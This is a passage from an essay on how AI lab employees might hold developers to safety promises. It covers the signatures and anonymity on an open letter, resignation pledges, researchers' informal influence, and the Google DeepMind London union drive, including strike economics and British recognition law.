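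This explains how Dario Amodei and so many other managers could sign, and why we can't infer from the signatures how many people would oppose Amodei if Anthropic broke a safety promise. Someone might sign because she is ready to resign over safety, or because the whole leadership has signed and it would look odd not to.

Although several chief scientists supported the letter, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers, and others worked at companies whose leaders had not endorsed the letter. But if people hide their names when making a request with this support, many more would probably hide them when threatening to leave.

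The machine learning researcher John Schulman, who also signed, said the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need a way to coordinate, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Common knowledge means that people know something, know that others know it, and so on. A worried researcher at OpenAI could now see that hundreds of her colleagues shared her concern, and they could see that she did. In the earlier example, that might raise each person's chance of signing a pledge from 10% to 30%, and so the chance of reaching the threshold from 3% to 84%. At least one signer was prepared to do much more than sign a letter, since Jacob Coxon was on the list six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

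The managers' signatures could also help staff later. If Anthropic lobbied against tools for slowing AI development, its employees could point out that Amodei had publicly asked for them. Accusing him of breaking his word would be easier than persuading colleagues to adopt a new principle.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thought the letter was too soft. He objected to its opening line, which says that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. He argued that if engineers disagreed as strongly about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately. In thezvi's view, the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because a stronger letter would have attracted fewer people and probably fewer companies. Organisers of a resignation pledge would have the same difficulty.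 Fewer colleagues would sign if the pledge asked more of them, but a pledge that committed them to nothing would not worry a developer.

The letter treated competition between developers as the main obstacle to slowing down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote when he signed that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In principle, the developers could solve this with their own version of the researchers' pledge, each agreeing to slow down once enough others had agreed. Schulman wanted them to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

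Two months later the White House announced its accord with the leading developers. It covered internal controls and outside audits, which could make a slowdown easier to check, but it did not set up the international effort the signers had asked for.

### Making the threat last

Open letters depend on anger and on a few people with the time to organise them. A developer can wait until the anger fades, as Alphabet perhaps did before dropping its weapons pledge. To enforce promises year after year, staff need a way to make new threats without having to organise from scratch each time.

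Some researchers may already have enough informal influence to do this. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite scientists whom companies are desperate to keep and who regularly criticise company policy in public. OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

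OpenAI said that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Sources close to the companies also told Curi that executives were responding to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. Individuals hold this sort of influence and can lose it. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and their colleagues will have noticed, whatever the three had done.

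A union could give staff a more permanent organisation. Google DeepMind's employees in London have come closest to forming one, and their campaign began when Alphabet dropped its weapons pledge. One remembered joining when "we really made a big deal about the principles", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The employees want Google to restore the pledge and end its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

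In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Only CWU members at DeepMind had voted on this, according to Computer Weekly, and not employees in general (Fortune, 2026), so reports that 98% of staff had voted for it were misleading. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a British conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to approve a ballot. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

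If the unions win, they will represent between 1,000 and 1,200 people. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organisers want a right to refuse work on certain projects for ethical reasons. That right would help enforce a promise not to build a kind of weapon, but not a promise to provide computing power, which a developer can break without asking anyone to do anything.

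DeepMind's management argues that a union can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law partly supports this. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but over other matters only if it agrees to. The staff could therefore win their ballot and still have no legal right to bargain over military contracts or safety tests.

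They could put pressure on Google in other ways, such as striking. A British strike ballot is somewhat like the pledge, because people vote in secret and the union can't call a lawful strike unless most voters support it. Striking is also much cheaper than resigning. A researcher who earns $500,000 a year loses about $2,000 for each working day on strike, and she keeps her job and can strike again next year. In the pledge example, she would have lost $2 million by resigning and could have done it only once.

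A short strike may also do the developer little harm. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who supported the union drive, told Steinhorn that companies couldn't withstand strikes because models such as Gemini and Claude need continuous maintenance. But the organisers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, interviewed in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), are less confident that tech workers know how to disrupt their employers. When tech staff at the New York Times went on strike on Election Day, the newspaper kept operating. A strike by the people who keep Gemini running might hurt Google within hours, but customers might not notice for months if its safety researchers stopped work.

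Tan and Redwine also think the industry is badly suited to the usual union strategy, in which organisers work quietly until they have a majority. They recommend starting with open disputes over specific grievances, so that workers find out what their employer fears. Liguori's case offers some support for this. She resigned over DeepMind's military contracts and then published her employment agreement, which banned her for life from criticising the company. DeepMind is now looking to change that clause for existing staff, before anyone has voted on a union.

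Unions remain rare in the industry. In the United States, only 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one, and high pay and shares have long made tech workers less interested in joining. Organising may be getting easier in Britain, where a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its offices, including King's Cross in London.

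A union might not use its power to enforce safety promises. It would have to represent capability researchers who would hate a long pause as well as colleagues who wanted one, and its members might vote to protect their jobs. DeepMind's organisers have campaigned mostly about military use, on which many of their colleagues already agree. One of them told Steinhorn that American researchers seem to worry more about AI's threat to humanity, and that this might be enough to start a union movement in the United States. As of early December 2026, DeepMind's London staff were still waiting to vote, and no union had forced a leading AI developer to keep a safety promise.
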